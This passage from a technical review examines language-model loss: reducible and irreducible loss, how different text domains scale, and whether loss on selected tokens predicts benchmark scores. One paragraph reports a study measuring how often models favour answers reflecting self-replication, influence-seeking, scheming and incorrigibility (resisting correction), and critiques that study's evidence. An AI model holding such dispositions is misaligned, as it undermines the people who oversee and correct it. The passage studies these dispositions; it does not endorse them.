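Ahdritz and colleagues tried to identify which tokens have reducible loss by checking whether a much larger model is confident about them. They compared small and large models from the same families, including Meta's LLaMA with 7 and 65 billion parameters. At positions where the small model's predicted entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, they labeled its uncertainty epistemic if the large model's entropy was close to zero, and "aleatoric-like" if the large model was about as uncertain as the small one.

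They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the small model's internal activations, to predict the label without access to the large model. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random token of one kind above a random token of the other, where guessing gives 0.5. On Wikipedia articles newer than the models' training data, the probe scored 0.93, while the best possible threshold on the small model's entropy scored 0.54. The small model's activations therefore contain information about what a larger model would know that is mostly absent from the small model's entropy.

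This version of the task was easier because it left out tokens between the two groups. When the researchers included them, accuracy fell from the high 80s to about 75%. Probes trained on Wikipedia also did worse on code, with an AUC of 0.79 for the same LLaMA pair and 0.67 for a pair of Pythia models.

A second method needs no larger model. The researchers showed the small model the prompt with one of its own candidate answers attached, then a marker for a new document, then the prompt again. They expected the model to adopt the suggested answer if it lacked a fact, and to be less affected by the example if the text was open-ended. This gave AUCs of 0.68 to 0.71 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model but barely beat chance on Pythia, at 0.53 to 0.54.

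To check that a network could behave this way, Ahdritz and colleagues built artificial questions with one-bit answers and a known loss floor. For some questions, they chose the answer at random once and never changed it, so the floor is zero. For the others, they chose a new random answer every time, so the floor is one bit. A model that hasn't memorized the fixed answers has a loss of about one bit on both kinds. Their trained model adopted an answer given in the prompt for the fixed questions, even when it was wrong, and ignored it for the others. The test is cleaner than real text because the first bit of every question indicated which kind it was.

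The labels on real text are circular, because the large model also has reducible loss. If a fact appears in only a few documents, both models may be uncertain about it, and the method will class the fact as unpredictable. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore write "aleatoric-like". If a well-calibrated large model is nearly certain about new text, the small model's uncertainty is almost surely reducible. But when the large model is uncertain, the loss may be irreducible, or both models may lack knowledge that would reduce it.

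### Loss above a reference model

Instead of comparing confidence, researchers can subtract one model's loss on a token from another's. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (2022), by Mindermann and colleagues, uses this to choose training examples. They train a second model on a separate set of held-out data and define

reducible holdout loss = loss of the main model − loss of the held-out model

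The second term is their estimate of the irreducible loss. The difference is small for an example that the main model has already learned, because its loss is low. It is also small for a mislabeled or ambiguous example, because the loss is high under both models. The difference is large when the main model does badly on something that can be learned from the held-out data.

The decomposition shows exactly what the difference measures. If r is the reference model, the expected difference in a context is

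[H(p) + D(p‖q)] − [H(p) + D(p‖r)] = D(p‖q) − D(p‖r)

Subtracting the reference model's loss cancels the unknown entropy, but it also subtracts the reference model's own reducible loss. If the main model's reducible loss in some context is 1.0 nat and the reference model's is 0.4, the difference is 0.6, which understates the main model's reducible loss by 0.4. The difference is negative whenever the reference model is worse, and it can also be negative on a single token by chance.

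*Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) notes that the estimate improves as the held-out set grows, because a reference model with more data has less reducible loss of its own. *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023) applies the method to language models with a small proxy model as the reference, because calculating the loss on every training text with a large one takes a lot of compute. Any token that only a large model could predict then has a high "irreducible" loss and a low score. "Irreducible" here means the loss that a particular model trained on particular data can't avoid, which differs from its meaning in a scaling law.

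Lin and colleagues calculate the same kind of difference for each token instead of each example. Their reference model for mathematics started from the same base model as the main model and trained on half a billion tokens of carefully chosen mathematical text. A token can therefore score highly because it is learnable or because it resembles the chosen text, and the score doesn't show which.

### Disagreement between models

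Two models that give different probabilities in the same context can't both be right. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use this to find reducible loss without a larger model. They take several models that differ only in their random seed, average their log probabilities, and rescale the result to add up to 1. The average loss of the separate models then splits into two parts above the floor:

mean loss − E = (mean loss − loss of the pooled prediction) + (loss of the pooled prediction − E)

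The first part, called the spread, doesn't depend on any estimate of E. It equals the average divergence from the pooled prediction to each model, so researchers can calculate it for a single context before seeing the next token. Suppose only two words are possible, and one model gives them probabilities of 80% and 20% while another gives them 20% and 80%. The pooled prediction is then 50% each, and the spread is 0.22 nats. If both models say 50%, the spread is zero, even if one word is certain to come next.

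The spread is a safe lower limit on the reducible loss, but a low one. Pooling three Delphi models with 9.7 billion parameters lowered the loss by 2.4%, from 0.446 to 0.435 nats per byte, while the fitted floors imply that 25% to 42% is reducible. Models with the same design and training data mostly make the same errors. The spread also shrank with model size more slowly than the rest of the reducible loss, and most slowly on difficult tokens. It may therefore make up a larger share of the reducible loss as models grow, though the size of that share depends on the floor.

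Ravanbakhsh and colleagues checked the method on individual contexts by comparing the spread with the divergence from a larger reference model, such as Qwen2.5-72B for the Qwen family. At the larger sizes, the spread predicted this divergence better than the model's entropy or a linear probe like the one Ahdritz and colleagues trained did. The estimated share changed with the choice of reference, so this check is circular in the same way as the other methods.

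### Why the floor moves

The entropy of the next token depends on what the predictor can see. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the question "What will the temperature be tomorrow?" as an example of purely aleatoric uncertainty. If the text before the question includes a weather forecast, much of that uncertainty disappears. On average, extra context never raises the entropy, although a surprising sentence can make a particular next word harder to predict.

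A fitted constant therefore applies only at the context length of the models used to fit it, and a model with a longer context could reach a lower loss. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) offers one explanation for the slow decline at long distances. It compares text from randomly generated grammars with the curves that Scheibner and colleagues measured, and assumes that most of the remaining decline comes from the reader gradually working out which rules a particular text follows.

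The floor also depends on which texts count as possible. The likely continuations of "Vänern is" differ between an encyclopedia and a holiday diary, so the entropy of the continuation changes with the mixture of documents. Floors also differ between kinds of text, and memorized pages can have losses far below the floor for new text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used recent web pages partly to reduce overlap with the training data, though new pages can still quote old ones.

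### At the floor, or not yet learned?

A token's loss curve alone can't show why the loss has stopped falling. In Michaud and colleagues' parity puzzles, a network's loss on an unsolved puzzle stays near 0.69 nats, the loss of a random guess. The loss on a fair coin toss recorded in a text would stay at 0.69 nats forever. The two curves look the same until the network solves the puzzle, and both would still look unpredictable when judged by the losses of a larger model that hadn't solved it either.

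If the token is at its floor, further training on it teaches the model nothing, and only more context could make it easier to predict. If the model just hasn't learned it, the loss may drop at a larger scale. The available tests can rule out the floor, but they can't confirm it:

| Observation | What follows |
|---|---|
| A larger model has a lower mean loss on many tokens of the same kind | The smaller model was above the floor |
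| Models trained with different seeds disagree in a context | At least one of them is above the floor there |
| The same model does better with more preceding text | The floor is lower for the longer context |
| Every available model agrees and the loss is level | Either explanation is possible |

Tokens in the last row also affect the constant in a scaling law. Suppose the loss on 5% of the tokens in a test set will fall by 4 nats each, but only at a scale nobody has reached. Their loss is flat throughout the measured range, so the fitted constant would include the 4 nats that scaling could later remove from each of them, which average 0.2 nats over the whole test set. That is about 12% of the 1.69 nats that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated for the constant.

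## Do different kinds of text scale at different rates?

The floor under a model's loss differs between kinds of text, and so can the speed at which the loss approaches it. Researchers can measure both by testing one family of models separately on each domain of a mixed corpus, such as web pages, books, code, mathematics and dialogue. Each domain d then has its own scaling law:

L_d(a) = k_d·a^(−α_d) + E_d

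### How two domains can differ

If two domains differ only in the constant k, the ratio of their reducible losses is the same at every scale. If they differ in the exponent α, the ratio changes with scale and the losses can cross. If they differ in the floor E, part of the gap remains no matter how large the models get.

Suppose the loss is 3·a^(−0.1) on prose and 6·a^(−0.3) on code, both floors are zero, and each domain makes up half of the test set.

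| Scale a | 1 | 32 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 3.00 | 2.12 | 1.50 | 1.06 |
| Code | 6.00 | 2.12 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Mean | 4.50 | 2.12 | 1.13 | 0.66 |
| Exponent of the mean at that scale | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

Code starts with twice the loss of prose, matches it at a scale of 32, and ends with a quarter of prose's loss. The exponent of the mean loss is the average of the two domains' exponents, weighted by each domain's share of the remaining loss. Code's share shrinks as scale grows, so the exponent of the mean loss moves towards 0.1, the exponent for prose.

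The true floor is zero, but this bend in the average curve is easy to mistake for a higher one. A power law plus a constant that passes exactly through the first three means has a floor of 0.41, and one fitted to the last three has a floor of 0.26.

### The order in which a model learns domains

Wang and colleagues grouped the learning times from their sigmoid fits by domain. Tokens from books, papers and general web pages had the earliest mean learning times, followed by mathematics and knowledge-oriented text, then question-and-answer text and explicit reasoning, and finally code.

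The drops differed little between domains. Across seven domains, excluding books and papers, the median size of a drop was between 0.97 and 1.05 times the overall median. The median sharpness varied more, from 0.84 times the overall median for English knowledge text to 1.14 times for code. Every domain's average pulse had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 with the overall average, where 1 means an identical shape. For two bell curves with the same centre, that would mean widths within about 7% of each other. But a sharp pulse is taller than a wide one of the same area, so the average mostly reflects the sharpest drops and might not show whether gradual learning was more common in one domain.

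If the drops are alike, a domain's loss curve depends on when its tokens improve, and a domain with many late drops keeps improving after others have slowed. The mean learning time alone doesn't determine the exponent, because two domains can have the same mean while one has its drops spread over much more of training.

### Code and general text

A domain that a model learns late can still have a low loss. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models on code alone, with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters and 2 to 128 billion tokens. They fitted the same formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for general text:

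| | Floor per token | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| General text | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

On these figures, halving the part of the loss that depends on model size takes about 4 times as many parameters for code and nearly 8 times as many for general text. The difference in the data exponents is too small to mean much, since different fits to Hoffmann and colleagues' results vary by more. The two studies also used different test sets and training methods.

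Luo and colleagues also compared code with natural language, using a more flexible formula, the Farseer law, whose exponents change with model size. They found that making the model larger helped more on code than on natural language, but code needed much more extra data for a similar improvement. They suggest that code needs more data because it is repetitive, so a model has to read a lot of it to find anything new.

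They tested this with three large runs that used the same amount of computation but divided it differently between parameters and data. The loss was 0.2568 with 20 tokens per parameter (the usual recommendation for general text), 0.2538 with 150 and 0.2585 with 424. The middle run was best, as the formula had predicted, but the size of its gain over the first depends on the floor. If the floor is 0.22, the middle run had 8% less reducible loss. The Farseer law, which fitted the 117 models slightly better, implies a floor of zero. The gain is then about 1%.

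### How gaps between groups change with scale

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, model the gap directly. They divide the loss on one group of texts by the loss on a reference group and fit a power law to the ratio:

G(F) = L_group(F) / L_reference(F) = γ·F^Δβ

F is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, γ sets the initial gap, and Δβ is the reference group's exponent minus the other group's. The other group improves faster than the reference and catches up if Δβ is negative, and falls further behind if Δβ is positive.

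They trained 255 models using between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations, 85 on each of three datasets: Common Pile (openly licensed text), DCLM Baseline (filtered web pages) and Nemotron-CC (web pages plus machine-written rephrasings). They then applied the formula to three cases.

The first was academic subjects, using MMLU questions, with science and mathematics as the reference. The table shows how far the other subjects lagged behind the reference at the smallest and largest amounts of computation.

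| Training text | Humanities | Social sciences | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 29%, then within 5% | 16%, then within 5% | 19%, then within 5% |
| DCLM Baseline | 21%, then 12% | 8%, then 2% | 4%, then level |
| Nemotron-CC | 21%, then 4% | 9%, then level | 8%, then level |

Held and colleagues conclude that the subjects converge, but their data stop too early to show whether the losses level off together. Their formula is a power law, so if Δβ is not zero, the ratio between two subjects' losses passes 1 and keeps changing in the same direction. With Nemotron-CC, the loss on humanities fell from 3.16 to 1.61 and the loss on science and mathematics from 2.45 to 1.56. If both trends continued, humanities would have the lower loss after about twice as much computation, and a gap would open in the other direction.

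Held and colleagues measured loss on written texts from the International Corpus of English, comparing each variety with American English. Loss fell on every variety as computation increased, but at different rates. With each tenfold increase, Canadian English improved by 0.3% to 0.5% relative to American English, Singaporean English stayed roughly level, Sri Lankan English fell behind by a further 0.5% to 0.9%, and Nigerian English fell behind by 0.3% to 0.8%. Across ten varieties, these rates of change had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84 with the number of English speakers online when the corpus was collected.

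Some of the paper's figures for models trained on Common Pile seem inconsistent. It puts Nigerian English about 5% behind and Singaporean English about 2% behind at 10²⁰ operations. But it also reports that the two varieties swapped places at 6×10¹⁹, and with slopes this small, they would be almost level at 10²⁰.

The lack of a floor in the formula is a bigger problem. Suppose two groups both have a reducible loss of a^(−0.5), but one has a floor of 0.2 and the other 1.0. As a grows from 1 to 100, the ratio of their losses rises from 1.7 to 3.7, although the model learns both at the same rate. Sri Lankan English could therefore appear to improve more slowly just because its texts contain more unpredictable content, such as unfamiliar names. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving out the irreducible loss can easily make a fitted exponent less than half its proper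 value.

The third case was AI risk. Anthropic had used language models to write 154 sets of questions about behaviors such as seeking influence or incorrigibility (resisting correction). Held and colleagues measured the average probability a model gave to the risky answers. The probability rose with computation for self-improvement, influence and self-replication. For scheming and incorrigibility, it changed by between −0.39 and +0.02 percentage points per tenfold increase in computation.

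They conclude that scale by default increases the risks tied to capability and influence, but not the adversarial ones. The numbers are weak support for this, since even the steepest decline would amount to about 1.2 points over a thousandfold increase in computation. The largest models also used only a tenth of the computation at which performance on the Inverse Scaling Prize's instruction-repeating task began to get worse, so the trends could still change direction. The models had not been further trained to follow instructions, and a model's agreement with a statement is weak evidence of what it would do.

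### Changing the training text instead

These comparisons use models trained on the same text and vary the test. *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead varies the training text and keeps the tests the same. A difference between two test domains may only mean that one of them is harder to predict, but when two models are tested on the same text, any difference between their curves has to come from training.

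Their collection, QualityPajama, consists of 23 versions of the same web crawl. They filtered 14 versions, for example by removing duplicates or offensive pages, and used a language model to rewrite some or all of the text in the other nine. They trained more than 2,000 models and tested them on web text and on parts of the Pile, a 2020 collection that includes court opinions, medical abstracts, books and emails.

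Changing the training text shifted the exponents of the scaling law as well as the constants, whereas earlier studies had found that changing a model's design mainly shifts the constants. Across 12 filtered versions of the text, the exponent for parameters ranged from 0.34 to 0.43 and the exponent for data from 0.18 to 0.25. Halving the part of the loss that depends on data would take about 15 times as much data at the highest data exponent and 47 times as much at the lowest. Versions with higher exponents also tended to have higher constants, so their loss started higher but fell faster. The curves therefore often crossed, and the best training text at a small scale was not always the best at a larger one.

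Some of the largest effects depend on extrapolation. Ardalani and colleagues report that removing exact duplicates cut the training set to 83% of its original size but made training 100 times more compute-efficient. The efficiency figure comes from a fit whose floor is 0.50 before deduplication and 0.05 after. In their appendix, they treat a floor below 0.1 as a failed fit, so the gain may be partly an artefact.

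Such failures, in which the fitted floor fell below 0.1, occurred in 59% of 299 pairs of training and test sets. They occurred in at most 23% of pairs on general text but in 92% to 100% on code, foreign-language and academic text. Models learn little about these three domains from web text, so they were still far from any floor. When the researchers pulled each floor towards a value calculated from word frequencies, only 3.3% of the fits failed, and the shifts in exponents remained. This makes it more likely that the shifts are real, although the researchers had chosen one number in that calculation to match the observed losses.

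The 12 versions provide a rough test of the idea that word frequencies determine the exponent. The steepness of a version's word-frequency distribution had a correlation of −0.37 with its exponent for parameters and about zero with its exponent for data. With only 12 points, a correlation weaker than about 0.58 could easily be chance. The quantization model concerns the frequency of skills, which word counts may not reflect, so these results don't refute that model.

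### Text, share or tokenizer?

Most of the difference in loss between domains seems to come from the text itself. Luo and colleagues trained their models only on code, so their loss can't be explained by code making up a small share of the corpus. The tokenizer can't explain the low loss floor for code either. Even if a code token covered only a third as many characters as an ordinary one, the floor for the same amount of text would be 0.66 for code, compared with 1.69 for general text.

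The evidence that the text determines the exponent is weaker. Cagnetta and colleagues predicted different data exponents for simple stories and Wikipedia articles, but the difference is only about 1.5 times the combined margin of error.

A domain's share of the corpus should affect the constant more than the exponent. Suppose that only a domain's own text lowers its loss, and that it makes up a fraction s of a corpus of D tokens. Its reducible loss is then

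k·(s·D)^(−α) = k·s^(−α)·D^(−α)

If α is 0.2, a domain with 1% of the corpus has 2.5 times the reducible loss it would have if it made up the whole corpus, and this ratio is the same at every D. The quantization model gives a similar result for model size. If two domains have the same α, a network that learns every quantum above a certain frequency learns quanta from the two domains in a fixed ratio, whatever that frequency is. So if the slopes for varieties of English really do follow the number of speakers, share alone can't explain them.

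Text from one domain may help or hinder learning in another. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) allows for this by fitting each domain with a scaling law that can also include tokens from other domains, and refitting it every 1,000 training steps.

Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, looked for effects of the training mixture on scaling in 52 open models whose mixtures are known. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the data exponent was 0.45 for models trained on a full mixture and 0.18 for models trained on the same mixture without code. Halving the part of the loss that depends on data would take about 5 times as much data with code in the mixture and 47 times as much without it. A single exponent for all the mixtures explained only 17% of the variation. A separate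 exponent for each mixture fitted perfectly, probably because each line passed through only a few models. Hamidieh and colleagues describe their estimates as associations. They measured loss on correct answers to programming problems, not on ordinary code.

Luo and colleagues tested the effect of other text more directly by repeating their 117 runs with training text that was 30% natural language, and again with 70%. At 940 million parameters, the models trained on pure code always had the lowest loss on code, even though the comparison favoured the mixtures, which had the same number of code tokens plus the natural language. According to the fitted formula, natural language clearly helps only below 200 million parameters, which is smaller than any model they trained.

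Held and colleagues found signs that model size matters more than data for gaps between groups. When they increased only the training data of a 40-million-parameter model, the curves for the varieties of English stayed almost parallel. When they increased only model size, the gaps shifted much as they had when both grew together. A 40-million-parameter model may be too small to learn the patterns of the rarer varieties however much text it is trained on, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of data in larger models.

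The tokenizer mainly affects comparisons of loss levels between kinds of text. If a model has a loss of 1 nat per token on both code and prose, but a token covers 3 bytes of code and 4.5 bytes of prose, the loss per byte is 0.33 for code and 0.22 for prose. For a fixed tokenizer and test set, converting from loss per token to loss per byte multiplies the scaling law's constant and floor by the same number and leaves its exponent unchanged.

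A different tokenizer could still change how hard a domain is to learn. Wang and colleagues found that Chinese tokens had slightly later learning times than English ones, and they list the way the tokenizer splits Chinese and the balance of the corpus as possible reasons. Their small run with a second tokenizer doesn't settle this, because it tested the average over a mixture of domains, not the order of the domains within it.

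## Can loss on selected tokens predict abilities?

Average loss covers millions of tokens, most of which have little to do with any particular ability, such as solving equations. Several groups have therefore measured loss only on tokens or documents that seem relevant. This is worth doing only if it predicts test scores better than average loss or model size, both of which already predict some scores well.

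### What average loss can predict

Xia and colleagues tested checkpoints from OPT models of six sizes on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. Each prompt contained two solved examples, and the model's answer was the option with the highest length-adjusted probability. Average accuracy closely followed perplexity on held-out text, regardless of model size. Training computation predicted accuracy less well, because small models usually scored higher than large ones trained with the same amount.

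All the OPT models trained on the same text, and Xia and colleagues warn that the relationship may be weaker between models trained differently. Accuracy on single tasks also fluctuated much more than average accuracy across tasks.

Better models gave higher probabilities to both right and wrong answers, and these probabilities diverged only late in training. On six tasks, accuracy rose suddenly once perplexity on ordinary text fell below about 8, a loss of 2.1 nats.

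Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, used average loss to forecast scores. They trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters on three training sets, and related loss to the average share of wrong answers by the formula

error = ε − k·e^(−γL)

where L is the average loss on held-out text and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. Since perplexity is e^L, the second term is a power law in perplexity.

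Gadre and colleagues forecast a larger model's error rate in two steps. They predicted its loss from its training computation and the ratio of training tokens to parameters, then converted that loss into an error rate. They fitted the second step to six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and forecast the results of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The table shows the difference between the forecast and measured error rates, as a percentage of the measured rate.

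| Training text | ARC-Easy (school science) | LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | HellaSwag (likeliest ending) | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 80% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 82% | 2.94% |

The forecasts were excellent for the average across tasks but poor for many individual tasks. Averaging over tasks cancels some of the differences between them, much as averaging over tokens smooths the loss curve. The 0.05% figure is also partly due to luck and the choice of models, because it rose to 10.6% when the researchers left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit.

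### When the same loss means different scores

Gadre and colleagues collected results on 46 tasks, but their main average used only the 17 on which at least one 154-million-parameter model scored at least 10 percentage points above chance. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined all 46 and found predictable improvement on 18, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to forecast.

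The accurate forecasts were for an average over tasks that small models had started to learn, so these results don't contradict them. Some of the irregular tasks may have been too hard for models of this size. But a developer can't assume that any one ability will follow the average.

The choice of held-out text can also reverse a comparison between models. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, which contains web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, which also includes code. When they plotted HellaSwag scores against loss on C4, the two groups fell on the same curve. The models trained on C4 appeared much better when the scores were plotted against loss on code in 100 programming languages. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, the RedPajama models improved sooner when the held-out text was C4, but the C4 models improved sooner when it was code.

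For example, suppose two models both score 40% on a test and both have a loss of 2.6 on web pages. On code, the first model's loss is 3.0 because it has seen hardly any, and the second model's loss is 1.6. The two models are at the same point on a graph of test score against loss on web pages. If the graph uses loss on code instead, the first model reaches 40% at a much higher loss, so its training text looks better.

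Small changes to a test also affect how scores change with scale. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell with scale in the data from Gadre and colleagues, but improved steadily in another group's models, which faced more answer choices. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, the other group's models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range. Lourie and colleagues found such differences on three of the ten tasks the two groups shared.

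### Scoring tokens with a reference model

Loss on a well-chosen set of tokens might avoid some of these problems. Lin and colleagues developed RHO-1 to choose training tokens, then tested whether loss on the chosen tokens tracks mathematics scores. The method calculates each token's excess loss, which is the loss of the model being trained minus that of a reference model trained on carefully chosen text. It then trains only on the 60% of tokens in each batch with the highest excess loss (70% for a larger model). The model still reads the other tokens as context.

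For example, suppose a batch has five tokens with these invented losses in nats:

| Token | Model in training | Reference model | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a sum | 2.5 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Symbol in an equation | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| User name on a forum | 7.0 | 6.9 | 0.1 |
| Comma | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Word in a casual remark | 1.5 | 1.9 | −0.4 |

The method trains on the first three. The user name is included despite its low excess loss because the method always keeps a fixed share of the batch.

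TinyLlama averaged 21.6% on nine mathematics tests after ordinary training on the mathematical web pages, and 38.1% after training with RHO-1. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 55.8% and 66.2%. When the reference model had trained on the same web pages instead of the text chosen for it, TinyLlama gained at most 3.3 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the chosen text, and not just from filtering out noise.

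Lin and colleagues compared loss on the selected tokens with the average score on GSM8K and MATH, two sets of math problems, at five checkpoints taken after 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 billion tokens of training. Scores rose as loss on the selected tokens fell. They also rose as loss on the unselected tokens increased, and Lin and colleagues conclude that reducing loss on every token isn't necessary.

This is weak evidence that loss on selected tokens can predict ability. The model was training on one set of tokens and neglecting the other, so one loss fell and the other rose as training continued. Mathematics scores also rose. Any quantity that rises or falls steadily during training will correlate closely with the scores across five checkpoints, even if it has nothing to do with mathematics. Lin and colleagues fitted their curve to those five points and report no test of it on other models or later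 checkpoints. The signs in their published formula also seem reversed, because as printed, it gives higher accuracy when loss on the selected tokens is higher.

The selection also uses text similar to the tests, because part of the reference model's training text came from MetaMath, a set of problems made by rewriting the training questions of GSM8K and MATH. Loss on tokens that this model predicts well is a reasonable measure of progress on those two tests, but it might be a poor measure of progress on other kinds of mathematics.

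### Tokens that need distant text

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) take another approach in *What Is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?*, choosing tokens by how much preceding text a model needs to predict them. They argue that average perplexity poorly measures how well a model uses long documents because most tokens depend only on nearby words.

Their method computes the loss on each token twice with a strong evaluator model, once with all the preceding text and once with only the most recent part. It keeps tokens that meet two conditions:

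- The longer context lowers the loss by a large amount.
- The loss with the longer context is low.

The second condition removes tokens that are nearly impossible to predict even with the distant text. If that text raises a token's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000, the loss falls by 4.6 nats, but the prediction still isn't useful. The researchers then measure other models' perplexity on the remaining tokens.

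Suppose 4% of tokens depend on distant text. Model A has a loss of 3.00 on these tokens and 1.90 on the rest, while model B has a loss of 2.00 on both. Model A looks better on average loss, at 1.94 compared with 2.00, although model B is much better at using distant text.

Fang and colleagues report correlations as strong as −0.96 between perplexity on the selected tokens and scores on long-context tests, far stronger than for ordinary perplexity. The correlation is negative because lower perplexity goes with higher scores. The rule for choosing tokens doesn't use the test scores, which guards against selecting tokens that match those scores by chance. But the selection depends on the evaluator model, because it leaves out any token whose distant clue the evaluator fails to use. The correlation also covers only existing models, for which the researchers could measure both loss and scores.

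### Documents whose loss follows test scores

The most direct approach is to search for text on which loss correlates with test scores. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, measured the losses of 90 public models on pages from tens of thousands of web domains. For each domain, they calculated the correlation across models between loss and benchmark scores. They then chose training text from the domains where models with lower loss tended to score higher.

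To test the choice, they trained new models with 160 million parameters and compared them on eight benchmarks. The models trained on their selected text beat those trained on text chosen by DSIR, an established method, on all eight. They hadn't used the new models to select the domains, so this is good evidence that the correlations contain useful information about training text. It doesn't show that loss on the selected domains can forecast a larger model's score. A page may teach something the benchmark requires, but loss on that page could still be a noisy measure of ability.

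### How chance produces good predictors

The more tokens or documents a search covers, the stronger the correlation with test scores it tends to find by chance. Even if the losses on all the candidates are unrelated to the scores, each will have some correlation with them in the sample, and the search picks the largest. The table shows the typical absolute value of this largest correlation if the candidates are independent of one another.

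| Number of models | Best of 10,000 candidates | Best of 1 million candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 30 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| 90 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

With 30 models and a million unrelated tokens, about 4,900 tokens would have a correlation stronger than 0.5.

Averaging the selected tokens makes a chance correlation look even stronger. Suppose a researcher has scores for 30 models and picks, from a million unrelated tokens, the 1,000 whose loss falls most consistently as scores rise. Each token's loss has a correlation of about −0.58 with the scores. The tokens share only this chance match, and averaging cancels most of their other variation. Their average loss would have a correlation of about −0.999 with the scores of these 30 models, but the expected correlation on 30 new models is zero.

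Real models from the same family have similar designs and training text, so 30 models from ten families may provide little more information than ten models. Neighbouring tokens also have related losses, so there are fewer independent candidates, but this helps only a little because even 10,000 candidates are enough to produce a strong match by chance.

Real token losses are also related to test scores because larger models usually have lower loss on most text and higher scores on most tests. Even loss on recipes might have a correlation of −0.9 with mathematics scores for this reason. A subset of tokens with a correlation of −0.93 may therefore predict the scores no better than average loss does. With 30 independent models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.93 runs from about −0.86 to −0.97.

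### A fair test

A sound test has to separate the choice of tokens from the measurement of how well they predict:

1. Choose the ability, the benchmark, the prompt format and the scoring rule before looking at token losses.
2. Divide the models into a selection group and a test group by family, so that close relatives are never in both. Put the largest models in the test group.
3. Choose the tokens using only the selection group.
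4. Fit the relationship between loss on those tokens and test scores, again using only the selection group.
5. Predict the scores of the test group and record the errors in percentage points.
6. Make the same predictions from average loss, from model size or computation alone, and from random sets of tokens of the same size.
7. Repeat the test on a second benchmark of the same ability, to check that the tokens don't just match the format of the first.

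In step 5, the researcher can either measure the new model's loss on the chosen tokens or forecast it from smaller models. Measuring it is useful when the benchmark is expensive to run, but it requires a trained model. To predict a model's ability before it is trained, the researcher has to forecast that loss too.

Forecasting loss on a subset is harder than forecasting average loss, which is smooth only because it covers many different tokens. If all the selected tokens depend on one skill, loss may stay level until a model learns that skill and then drop on all of them at once. Loss on a narrow subset can therefore be closely related to an ability and still not show that the ability is about to appear. Gadre and colleagues saw a related problem with whole domains. For models trained on C4, they forecast loss on German text reliably, but their forecasts of loss on code were often far off.

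### Loss against scale alone

In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) compared forecasts made through loss with forecasts from scale alone. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted their formulas to the smaller runs, and predicted scores for runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation as the largest run used for fitting.

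The forecasts through loss went from computation to loss and from loss to accuracy. In this kind of forecast, the loss is usually the loss on the correct answers to the benchmark questions, which is the simplest form of loss on selected tokens. The direct forecast left out the loss and used the formula

−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, C is training computation, and A and α are constants fitted to each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, the researchers rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero.

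| Forecast | Average error on larger runs |
|---|---|
| Computation to accuracy, power law | 2.0% |
| Computation to accuracy, curve with one bend | 2.7% |
| Computation to loss to accuracy, straight line | 6.7% |
| Computation to loss to accuracy, S-shaped curve | 6.4% |

The loss measures accounted for more than 95% of the variation in accuracy among existing models, but the forecasts that used loss had more than three times the error of the best direct forecast. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up over the two steps of forecasting loss and then predicting accuracy from it. For example, if accuracy rises by 40 points for each nat that loss falls, an error of 0.05 nats in the forecast loss shifts the accuracy forecast by 2 points, before any error in the second step.

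The averages in the table probably cover only some of the 12 benchmarks, because Krajewski and colleagues report elsewhere that the power law had an average error of 4.7% over all 12. The largest error was 13%, on a set of programming problems. They found that forecasts became reliable only above a certain amount of computation, which differed between tasks.

Scale alone predicts abilities only if the training recipe stays the same. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4 instead of their mixture of web pages, code and mathematics, the models scored no better than chance on code and mathematics. A formula based only on computation would not have predicted this, but loss on mathematical text probably would have.

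Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, found the same limitation in 92 open models. Their predictions from parameter count and number of training tokens improved by 3% to 28% on each of the 12 benchmarks when they also used the models' design and training text. Many developers don't publish what their models trained on, so the researchers also had each model generate 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt and sorted them by type. Where they could check, the share of web-like text in these samples correlated at 0.92 with the share in the real training text.

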